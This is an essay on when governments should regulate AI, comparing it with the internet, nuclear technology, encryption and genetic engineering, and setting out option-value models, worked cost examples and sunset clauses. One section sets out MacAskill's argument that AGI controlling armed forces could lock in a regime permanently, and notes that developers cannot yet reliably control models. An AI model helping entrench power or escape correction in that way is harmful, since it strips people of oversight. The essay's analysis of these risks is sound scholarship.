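Kim thinks the most important difference is that the state built the internet's foundations, while private companies built AI's. In the internet's first two decades, a Defense Department agency set the research agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols and universities did much of the building. Companies that arrived later worked within that design, so governments could still influence the network through standards and purchasing. AI companies used their own money and designs. According to Stanford University's AI Index, which Kim cites, nearly 90 per cent of notable AI models released in 2024 came from industry. Kim argues that governments have therefore lost influence over the technology and can no longer see where it is going. The companies don't fully know either, since they often learn what a larger model can do only after training it.

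The history of the 1990s supports only part of this. The NSF paid only part of the cost of its backbone, and in 1995 it gave up control over who could connect. Open protocols also had no owner for governments to give orders to. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, recounts that American officials once asked the IETF to change its protocols so that they could lawfully intercept communications, and the IETF refused. By contrast, a government that wants a chatbot changed can identify the company responsible for it.

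Governments also did more for AI than Kim implies. In The New Atlantis' *How the State Built This AI Moment* (2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm note that governments had been supporting AI with national strategies, tax breaks and research grants since at least 2017. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so Doezema and Frahm reject the idea that law always lags behind technology. Their correction is fair, but the public sums were small. One of their examples is $140 million from the NSF for seven research institutes, while Amazon alone planned about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI. The AI Act was early, but its first draft left out the models that soon mattered most, general-purpose ones like those behind ChatGPT, partly because large technology companies lobbied for that.

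*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the division of power more exactly. A few companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it, while states keep power over markets, infrastructure, essential supplies and the companies themselves. If that is right, a technology's private origin matters less than whether a government still controls something its makers need. Kim's proposal rests on the same idea. When genetically modified crops appeared in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe, rather than trying to compete with the companies that made them.

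### Money, chips and speed

The NSFNET backbone cost about $10 million a year, a tiny sum beside Amazon's budget. Telephone companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on their networks later in the decade, which narrows the gap, but anyone could then use those networks to start a search engine with a few computers. A company that wants to compete with the leading AI models has to spend at least hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it has anything to sell, though starting a company that uses somebody else's model is still cheap. If Klepper's reasoning about car factories applies to AI, the field will probably close to new model makers well before it closes to new application makers.

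AI depends on a few suppliers in a way that the early internet did not. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a small number of factories make nearly all of the most powerful AI chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. This concentration should make late rules easier to enforce, much as late rules on American cars were easier to enforce because a handful of companies made nearly all of them. Barnett fears that governments will lose this advantage as chips spread to more owners and countries. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI.

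Better training methods could also make the chips matter less. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today. Training an equally capable model in the same time would take only 100 chips after a little over six years at the slower rate, or after less than two years at the faster one. That range is too wide for anyone to predict how long control over chips will remain useful.

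AI has also spread faster than the internet did. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, had 100 million weekly users a year later and reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. The internet had about 16 million users at the end of 1995 and took roughly another ten years to reach a billion. The comparison is not quite fair, because people could use a chatbot on the computers, phones and connections they already had.

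How easy an AI system is to change depends on where it runs. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user overnight, which nobody could ever do with the internet's addresses or routes. Users may still resist, as they did when OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in August 2025. The company gave it back to paying customers within days, after many of them complained that they missed it.

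A company cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, once it has published them. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, even when its maker wants to delete it.

### Four historical comparisons

Vermeer compared generative AI, which produces text and images, with four technologies that influential people had proposed as models for governing it.

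| Technology | Why it may be a good guide to AI | Why it may be a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Civilian and military uses, very expensive to develop, possibly catastrophic | Its dangerous products are physical, while AI's are software |
| The internet | Information technology, mostly civilian, with private companies in the lead | Its early developers saw no serious danger to human life |
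| Encryption | Software with civilian and military uses | Governments developed it first, and its risks were probably smaller |
| Genetic engineering | Researchers themselves warned of the risks and asked public bodies for guidance | Researchers agreed on the risks, and strict rules already covered the work |

The nuclear case has turned out better than people expected at the time. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Governments couldn't take back leaked nuclear secrets, so they concentrated on things they could monitor, such as nuclear material, test explosions and missiles.

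Vermeer treats encryption as a cautionary example. For about two decades the United States classed strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Determined users obtained it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign ones. Engineers also wrote standards that allowed deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, and researchers were still finding security holes connected with it in 2023, more than twenty years after the government had dropped most of the restrictions. The rule was easier to change than the equipment built to comply with it. Of the four technologies, Vermeer lists only encryption as having no physical parts that a government could control, which helps explain why the export rules failed to stop knowledge and software from spreading.

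Genetic engineering shows how much a pause in research depends on agreement among scientists. Scientists everywhere observed the pause of the 1970s, when the field was fairly small and its researchers worried about the same technical dangers. By 2018 the field was larger and the disputes were partly ethical. That year a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. His work violated Chinese regulations, and other researchers who knew about it had not stopped it. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models lacked the kind of agreement that supported the 1970s pause, and Vermeer observes that even many of its signatories ignored it.

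Vermeer's advice on which of the four precedents to follow depends on how dangerous AI is and what building it requires. If AI is dangerous and needs scarce equipment that can be tracked, governments could borrow from nuclear inspections. If it poses little danger, they could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer recommends the approach that worked for genetic engineering and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

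This scheme is useful, but a single model can move from one category to another. By Barnett's figures, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. A government could detect the training much as it would detect a uranium plant. Once someone copies the weights, the model is more like encryption software. The internet seems to be the best guide to uses of AI in which mistakes do little harm, but a poor guide to the uses that worry Barnett.

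### What had hardened by December 2026

In the table, "settled" means that changing something would cost more than any one company or government is likely to bear. "Settling" means that alternatives still exist but are becoming more expensive. The rest is still open.

| Layer | State | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread use of chatbots | Settled | Two services with about a billion users or more |
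| Which chatbot people use | Open | ChatGPT and Gemini are growing at similar rates |
| Who makes the leading models | Settling | The lead changes often, but among a few companies |
| Businesses' choice of supplier | Settling | Switching is possible but uncommon |
| Data-centre sites | Settling | Very large investments in buildings and power |
| Chips in use | Open | Most of the chips in use two years from now have yet to be sold |
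| Advertising in chatbots | Open | Companies have made opposite choices |
| Standards for agents | Settling | Rivals share one protocol for connecting to tools |
| Law | Open | Postponed duties in Europe, voluntary promises in the United States |

OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users was about 50 per cent higher than the one it reported in October 2025. Google's Gemini app grew about as fast. Alphabet said in October 2026 that the app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. In the simple urn model, which assumes that each person chooses only once, ChatGPT's twelvefold growth since 2023 would leave the outcome more than 90 per cent settled. But people can use two chatbots on the same day.

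The lead in quality changes hands even more quickly. A Google model took first place in late October on an index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. By mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead, followed by a model from OpenAI and then another from Google. This turnover is weaker evidence of openness than it looks, because the same few companies keep trading places. But ChatGPT is now four years old, and when Netscape's first browser was that old, Google had existed for only a few weeks. A little-known company could still win, though it would need much more money than Google did.

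Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another alternative to the leading companies. The best of them come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading models. They limit what the leading companies can charge, and they let a business keep using a model even if its maker closes. They keep the market open to competition, but nobody can recall a released model to restrict a dangerous ability.

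A person can switch chatbots by opening a different app, and a programmer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. Businesses still tend to stay with the same supplier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in a 2025 survey that only 11 per cent had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 to 25 per cent over about eighteen months, presumably because much of the new spending went to other suppliers. Default placements could make switching rarer, as they did in search. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would power a new version of Apple's assistant, Siri. In the search case, Judge Mehta had already barred Google from exclusive deals for its Gemini app.

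The chatbot is a design choice that may be becoming fixed. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) urges designers to resist converging on it. The paper proposes systems that do not depend on conversation, and modular systems that serve as infrastructure for other products. Companies already sell agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with other software, but people still usually instruct them by typing into a chat window.

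Data centres are the clearest case of sunk capital. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that expensive, long-lived assets create inertia because infrastructure and supply chains are costly to change once established. But the chips inside data centres go out of date much sooner than the buildings. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the total in use grew at that rate, three-quarters of the computing power in use eighteen months from now would come from chips not yet sold. Barnett wants governments to require that new chips report their location. Such a rule would not cover existing chips, but it would still cover most of the world's computing power fairly soon.

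Advertising came to chatbots early, as it did to the web. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for Americans on its free and cheapest plans, while Anthropic promised to keep them out of Claude. Both companies still earned most of their revenue from subscriptions and business customers. The closest parallel to the browser makers' decision about cookies is whether a company may use what people tell a chatbot to target ads elsewhere. Meta began doing this in most countries in December 2025, and people who use its chatbot cannot opt out. This practice could become standard before AI companies have decided how much they need advertising.

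Agents need a common way to connect to other software. Anthropic published one, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a new foundation that it had set up with OpenAI and others. The first version had no standard way for a remote service to check who was allowed to connect. The developers added one after four months, when few products depended on the protocol. Critics of the early internet wish its designers had done roughly the same. Jedlička compares early decisions about AI to Parliament's choice of a railway gauge in 1846. For agents, the comparison probably overstates how permanent such choices are, because writing software that translates between two protocols is much cheaper than moving railway track.

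In Europe, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to begin in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on 2 December. The law had barely hardened, since legislators both loosened and tightened it little more than two years after passing it.

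The US Congress has still not decided whether to override state laws. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The White House said on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. No statute obliges the companies to keep these promises, so the accord is easy to revise or abandon. Auditors and safety staff could gradually become a group with an interest in keeping it, as Pierson would expect, but in December 2026 most of the work under the accord had barely begun.

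American courts have not settled whether companies may train models on copyrighted works without permission. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) counts 142 lawsuits on the subject. Butterick represents the plaintiffs in eight of them. The federal government has sided with the companies and recently told the court in one case against OpenAI that such training is fair use.

### If adoption is slow

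Two arguments about the speed of change, if correct, would alter how long any of these layers is likely to stay open. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for scepticism about inflated claims for AI, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that there is more time than most people suppose.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing an AI method, such as the large language model, from building products with it and from people's decisions to use those products. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Organisations have to retrain staff and change their procedures, and they move most cautiously where mistakes are dangerous. The largest economic and social effects come only when a technology has spread through many industries, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect these effects to take decades, during which people and institutions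 can adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their original essay counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) keep the main claim but call AI transformative and expect its abilities to continue improving quickly. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They do not see this as a reason to relax, and ask whether better institutions could test drugs faster. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. When they tested whether leading agents could already do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers, though the agents were improving rapidly at tasks whose answers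 a computer can check.

Reports from November 2026 support this account of adoption. Economists told Kevin Warsh of the US Federal Reserve that firms, more than the technology, set the pace, and that use of AI was "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that businesses are spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their workers, but most have not worked out what to do next. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, finds the pattern so ordinary that it is boring. A few enthusiasts experiment, other people watch them, and most wait until a tool is obviously useful. Vinsel does not doubt that the tools work, and says historians already know they are useful for research.

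However, the window for shaping a technology can be short even when adoption is slow. Browser makers settled the default for third-party cookies when only a small part of the world was online. Similarly, a company can publish a model's weights or win control of a market long before most hospitals have reorganised around AI. Legislatures are also slow. If hospitals take twenty years to adapt to AI and Congress takes twenty years to pass a law about it, the law will arrive only when hospitals have already adapted.

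Bommasani worked on both this essay and the California report, which urged the state to act early. The essay's position is compatible with the report's if the early measures mostly gather information, as SB 53 does.

### If AI makes arrangements permanent

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that some choices could become far harder to reverse than anything in the history of the internet. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), it runs roughly as follows:

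1. Governments and values have always changed, because leaders die, their successors think differently, institutions drift from their founders' aims, and rivals or new inventions upset the existing order.
2. AGI could remove most of these causes. A government could train one to enforce a constitution, give it authority over robot soldiers and police, and store copies in several places. It could reload the original from time to time to check that later versions had kept the same goals.
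3. AGI would probably also speed up research, so the other technologies this requires might arrive within years or decades.
4. During such rapid progress, a small lead could make one country or group much stronger than everyone else.
5. People in power usually try to stay there, and each secure period would give them time to prepare a longer one.

In the last step, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", leaders who can be fairly sure of ten years in power use that time to secure the next twenty, then forty, and so on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that AI could let countries make commitments they cannot take back, such as a threat to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating would do them great harm.

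Whether such a regime would last for ever depends on how its risks change. Suppose that the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each. After ten periods, or a little over 10,000 years, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of having survived, and that chance would keep falling towards zero. If the risk also halved each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. To last for ever, therefore, a regime would need rulers who kept getting better at avoiding failure. Even if the risk stayed at 10 per cent per period, the regime could last longer than all of recorded history.

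MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen, but he thinks it is likely enough to matter. I think the fourth step is the weakest. In December 2026, several companies in two countries were within months of one another in AI development, and no government was close to the dominance the argument requires. MacAskill would reply that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, which is possible but untested. He also accepts that several powers could last indefinitely if defence is much easier than attack.

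The second step has problems too. Developers still cannot reliably make a model do what they intend, so a ruler who gave one control of the army would be taking an enormous risk. Even a loyal AGI would have to apply its constitution to situations its drafters never imagined, and reloading the original would not show what the drafters would have wanted.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects to the word "forever" because any power ruling the Earth would meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That would not help the people living under it before then. MacAskill also worries that one culture could crowd out all the others, and by Hanson's account he wants a central power strong enough to stop change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson's more practical objection is that a power that strong would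 be well placed to make its own values permanent.

Governments could lose important options even if nothing becomes permanent. Barnett lists 15 developments that could prevent them from restraining AI, and judges four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the release of a dangerous model. These are one researcher's judgments, and at least one of them seems optimistic. Barnett counts the political influence of AI companies as reversible, but American governments have spent years trying to reduce the power of Google and Meta without yet breaking up either company. Barnett also warns that governments may not notice when they pass a point of no return. Nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips it would take to make a limit on large training runs unenforceable.

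## Is it better to act early or to wait?

Even a government that could foresee a point of no return might do better not to act before it. An early rule has drawbacks even if the technology turns out to be harmless. But people may suffer harm while the government waits, or the technology may become too hard to change. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, starting with whether to build on wild land.

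### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when nobody knows how much people will value it. Development is permanent, but a government that waits can still develop the land later. Waiting therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call option value, because the government can use what it learns in the meantime. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made a similar argument about a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk.

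Suppose the road is worth 10, and the forest has a 60 per cent chance of being worth nothing and a 40 per cent chance of being worth 20. The forest's average value is 8, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the road at once, for an expected gain of 2. Now suppose the planner can wait a year, at a cost of 1, and learn what the forest is worth. The planner then builds only if the forest is worthless, for an expected gain of 6 minus 1, or 5.

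Later economists found exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than most economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people are very reluctant to accept less now for more later.

Both sides of the AI debate can appeal to option value, the benefit of keeping choices open. A government that waits can still pass a law next year, while a strict law might drive away companies that never return. But publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, and a government that does nothing allows companies to do it. Applying the argument means comparing how hard it would be to undo the rule with how hard it would be to undo the technology.

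Climate policy involves the same comparison. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action. Studies with realistic figures typically find that the permanence of emissions matters more than the value of waiting.

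### A worked example

A simple example with invented figures shows how much the answer can depend on a single number. The units could be billions of dollars.

- An early rule costs 15 and prevents all harm.
- The technology has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful.
- If the government waits and the technology is harmful, it does 20 of harm before anyone acts.
- The government can then repair the problem for 20, unless the technology has become impossible to change, in which case society loses 100. The probability that it has become impossible to change is h.

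The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × [20 + 20(1 − h) + 100h], which comes to 12 + 24h.

| h | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of the early rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 13.2 | 15 |
| 0.125 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 15 |

Waiting is better only if h is below 0.125, but the government may have a third choice. Suppose h is 0.5 and the government can reduce it to 0.05 by taking a reversible step that costs 1. For example, it might require companies to keep a new AI model on their own servers for a year before publishing the weights. The total expected cost is then 1 + 13.2 = 14.2, which is lower than that of either the early rule or waiting without this step.

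The size of the worst outcome also matters. If the irreparable loss were 1,000 instead of 100, waiting would be better only if h were below about 1 per cent. This is one reason people who fear a catastrophe from AI want early action even if they think one is unlikely.

The early rule looks better here than it might in practice, because the example assumes that it prevents all harm. When h is 0.5, the expected loss is 24. If legislators misjudged the danger and the rule prevented only half of that loss, acting early would cost 15 plus 12, or 27 in all, which is worse than waiting. The rule has to prevent at least 62.5 per cent of the expected loss to justify its cost. The case for acting early therefore depends on legislators knowing enough to write a good rule, as well as on the window closing.

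Researchers have done less to measure h than any of the other numbers. Companies can estimate what a rule would cost them, and researchers can count harm as it happens. But estimating h means judging how hard a technology will be to change years from now, which nobody has measured even for old technologies. Two people who agreed on everything else could give opposite advice if one thought h was 0.1 and the other 0.2.

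### A model of slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but might prove dangerous. Their model works as follows:

1. Every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster.
2. There is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average.
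3. When it arrives, each industry that uses the new technology has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back. An industry that cannot switch back suffers permanent damage, which grows as the technology becomes more capable.
4. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. After 20 quiet years, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls from 20 to about 8 per cent.

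Under these assumptions, the industries with the least to lose should switch first and the others follow gradually. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

In the model, the faster growth that a better technology brings can justify slower adoption, for two reasons. The damage also grows faster, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The model discounts the future by 4 per cent a year, so damage that grows by 3.8 per cent a year hardly shrinks in present value. A permanent loss then counts as 500 times the first year's damage, compared with about 71 times when growth is 2.6 per cent. If the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

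Acemoglu and Lensman assumed, rather than measured, the 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back, which plays much the same role as h. Putting 5 per cent into their formula, with everything else unchanged, cuts the time to full adoption to about 15 years in the slower-growth case and 24 in the faster one. The model therefore supports the claim that irreversibility is a reason for caution more strongly than the claim that AI should take half a century to spread.

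Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at different rates in different industries, or barring it from the most dangerous industries until it seems safe. They compare this with the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act. They also warn that the model's numbers are very uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if other rules prevented misuse.

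Speed can matter even when there is nothing more to learn about a technology's dangers. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which workers who lose their jobs to AI must wait for a limited number of retraining places. In the main scenario, shortening the transition by 70 per cent raises the share who leave the workforce for good from 8 to 26 per cent. The faster transition improves overall welfare only if AI will raise labour productivity by more than a further 7.2 per cent.

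### Learning by using a technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objected that people discover some harms only through use. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in tests but change how people behave once millions use it. If so, people learn little by waiting.

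In a small example based on Gans's model, a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 26 per cent chance of also causing harm of 4 in each. The expected harm per period is 1.04, slightly more than the benefit, so people should reject the technology if they could learn nothing from using it. But suppose full use in the first period would certainly reveal any harm, and half use would have a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. If no harm appears, everyone adopts the technology in the second period.

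| Use in the first period | Expected net benefit if people can undo it | Expected net benefit if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Full | 0.70 | −0.08 |

If people can undo adoption, the best choice is to use the technology fully straight away and learn from the results. If they can't, a partial trial is better, and full use is worse than doing nothing. Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that irreversibility is a reason for caution, but shows that caution may mean a limited trial instead of a delay.

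People can identify only some of a technology's harms without using it. Koen Holtman worked out from the design of cookies that companies could use them for tracking, but nobody could have worked out Facebook's social effects from its design in 2004. People don't always learn much from using a technology either, as the long histories of leaded petrol and CFCs show. Use reveals a harm only if somebody independent is looking for it.

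Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combined both kinds of learning. They recommend limiting how much a company can scale up a technology in a given period, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. A company may have good reason to go slower than the limit if it expects to learn something important, and in the model this does not make society worse off. The limit restrains only companies that would otherwise go too fast, so the regulator does not need to know exactly what a company has learned or how much it cares about harm to others. However, the model includes only one company and assumes that the regulator can measure scale and enforce the limit perfectly. A government whose companies had foreign rivals might find the policy much harder to maintain.

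The best time for a pause in AI development also depends on what safety researchers can learn at each stage and how long it stays useful. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an early pause for safety research protects more of the development that follows, but the findings may go out of date as models change. A later pause lets researchers study stronger models, but it leaves earlier development unprotected and may itself be more dangerous. If research is equally productive at any time and its results stay useful, pausing first is best. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would lose their value.

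Companies deciding whether to adopt AI have a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares full deployment with waiting and with a small pilot. A company that waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about how to use AI in its own work, while one that runs a pilot can learn this at limited cost. The paper also repeats an older warning that a choice like this is a real option only if the company can actually stop later and its losses are limited. The warning applies to governments too. A trial of AI in hospitals would not be a real option if it left them without the staff to go back to the old system.

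### Collingridge's remedy

The reversible step in the worked example is close to what Collingridge advised. Genus and Stirling found that people who cite his dilemma often reduce his advice to watching for mistakes, but it went much further. Collingridge thought people seldom know enough to choose the best technology, so they should choose one whose faults they can correct. He called this quality corrigibility. In a passage that Croy quotes, Collingridge called a decision easy to correct if "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and its costs are small and easy to remove. This led to several pieces of practical advice:

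- Develop several technologies side by side, so that nobody depends on only one.
- Prefer many small units to a few very large ones.
- If nobody knows what a correction would cost, choose options with low fixed costs, because people lose less money if they abandon them.
- Prefer technologies that still work fairly well when people have made a mistake.

Following this advice often means giving up economies of scale. Collingridge thought the savings from scale could be misleading, because large systems are slow and expensive to correct. He looked for long construction times, large units, heavy investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. The largest AI data centres seem to share these features, although companies replace their chips fairly often.

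Collingridge also described how a forecast can help make itself true. An electricity company that expects demand to grow builds large power stations to avoid running short. Customers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, which seems to confirm the forecast, so the company builds more. The company never finds out whether energy efficiency would have been cheaper. Companies now building data centres to meet expected demand could make the same mistake.

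Genus and Stirling sympathise with Collingridge but identify two weaknesses. One is that he did not explain who should count as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions when powerful companies disagreed with them. The other is his proposal that interest groups share power, each with a veto. This could make mistakes harder to correct, because any group that gained from a mistake could refuse to change it.

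The other weakness is that Collingridge preferred small steps, which may be too slow for something as urgent and widespread as climate change. Genus and Stirling suggest that many small steps can add up to a large change, but accept that this does not fully solve the problem.

Croy makes a more basic objection, that flexibility costs money and nobody can say early on how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, nobody had the instruments to monitor air pollution from cars, so nobody could have estimated what monitoring it would cost. The mistakes that flexibility would let people correct might also turn out to be trivial. If speed is essential, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be more sensible. Croy therefore recommends developing some technologies that are easy to correct, without requiring every technology to be.

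The worked example supports Croy's view that prediction is necessary. The reversible step is cheaper than the early rule only if it costs less than 1.8, and calculating that limit requires estimating the chance and size of the harm. But Collingridge was right that people can judge some kinds of flexibility from the technology alone. For example, an AI model's maker can withdraw it from a server but cannot recall published weights, and people can know this without predicting what will go wrong with the model.

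### Laws that age badly

Laws can also be hard to correct, and laws about new technologies are especially likely to need correcting. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), looks back at the Telecommunications Act of 1996 in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026). He warns that legislators "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today", which makes it harder for a law to keep up with events.

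Wheeler nevertheless admires part of the Act. Congress concentrated on competition rather than trying to predict which digital technologies would succeed. It told the FCC to deal with companies that controlled something their rivals needed, such as the line into a customer's home. The FCC carried this out through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. Even so, Wheeler concludes that "scale won," as broadcasters and cable companies merged and much of the old AT&T came back together.

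For AI, Wheeler wants rules about how dominant companies behave instead of rules about particular models. Companies that control chips, computing power or leading models would have to offer access on fair terms, even to competitors. An independent agency would enforce this and adapt its rules as the technology changed. This approach would probably stay useful longer than a list of technical requirements, but by his own account Congress tried something similar in 1996 and the industry became concentrated anyway. Wheeler answers that competition policy needs constant attention, so its success would depend heavily on whether later governments kept that up.

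Wheeler's claim that the Act did not address the internet is broadly true of its competition rules but not of Section 230, which mattered more to the web than the parts that took up most of the FCC's time. Legislators evidently could not tell which part of their law would matter most.

Congress has also been slow to revise communications law. *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act as the only significant amendment to the Communications Act of 1934. If Congress were as slow to revise an early AI law, people might have to live with it for decades.

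Giving an agency power to update the rules is one solution, but companies can't fully rely on rules that officials can easily correct, and frequent changes can discourage investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* points out that companies can't recover most of what they invest, so they have good reason to wait if the future is unclear. Stable and credible policy may therefore encourage more investment than tax incentives do.

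### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires someone to reconsider the law by a certain date. Both are meant to let lawmakers act early without making a mistake permanent.

The worked example shows roughly what a sunset clause could be worth. Suppose that 5 of the early rule's cost of 15 is immediate and the other 10 comes later. If the technology is harmless and the rule expires before the later costs arise, society saves 10. Since the technology has a 70 per cent chance of being harmless, the expected cost of the rule falls from 15 to 8, which is less than the cost of waiting even when h is zero.

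This calculation assumes that the legislature lets the rule expire once it is no longer needed, and that people can find out while the rule is in force whether the technology is harmless. If Gans is right that some harms appear only through use, a rule that keeps a technology out of use may prevent anyone from learning that the rule is unnecessary.

In practice, temporary American laws have often outlasted their original expiry dates. Congress made its three-year ban on new internet access taxes permanent. In 2002 it created a three-year programme to share insurers' losses from terrorism, which it has since extended to the end of 2027. In 2001 Congress set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

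But some laws do expire. The other two surveillance powers lapsed in 2020. The federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons, which Congress passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, ended in September 2004. Many people still thought the weapons ban was needed, so its expiry is poor evidence that sunset clauses remove only bad laws. A law with a sunset clause ends unless Congress renews it, so inaction helps the law's opponents.

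Review clauses have a mixed record too. The GDPR requires the European Commission to report on it every four years, but the 2020 and 2024 reports led to no change in its main rules. The Montreal Protocol's review clause worked much better. Governments must reassess the protocol's controls at least every four years using the latest scientific and technical evidence. They can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without every country having to ratify a new treaty. Many review clauses lack such an easy way to act on a review's findings.

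A few well-known examples cannot show how often such clauses work. A better test would compare similar laws passed with and without expiry dates.

### Acting on partial knowledge

Some risks are much easier to control early than others. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way, so a regulator can know what a new factory's smoke will do without understanding everything about the factory. Risky scientific research can also be fairly easy to control, even when nobody knows how dangerous it is, because public agencies fund much of it and the researchers often know one another. When some biologists wanted to make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily between mammals, the US government paused funding while experts assessed the risk.

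Parson thinks a technology is harder to control when its effects depend on how people respond, as with smartphones, or when its name covers many different things. He puts AI in the second group. A law about "AI" in general may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. The EU's ban on apps that make fake nude images largely avoids this problem because it covers one use that people already know is harmful.

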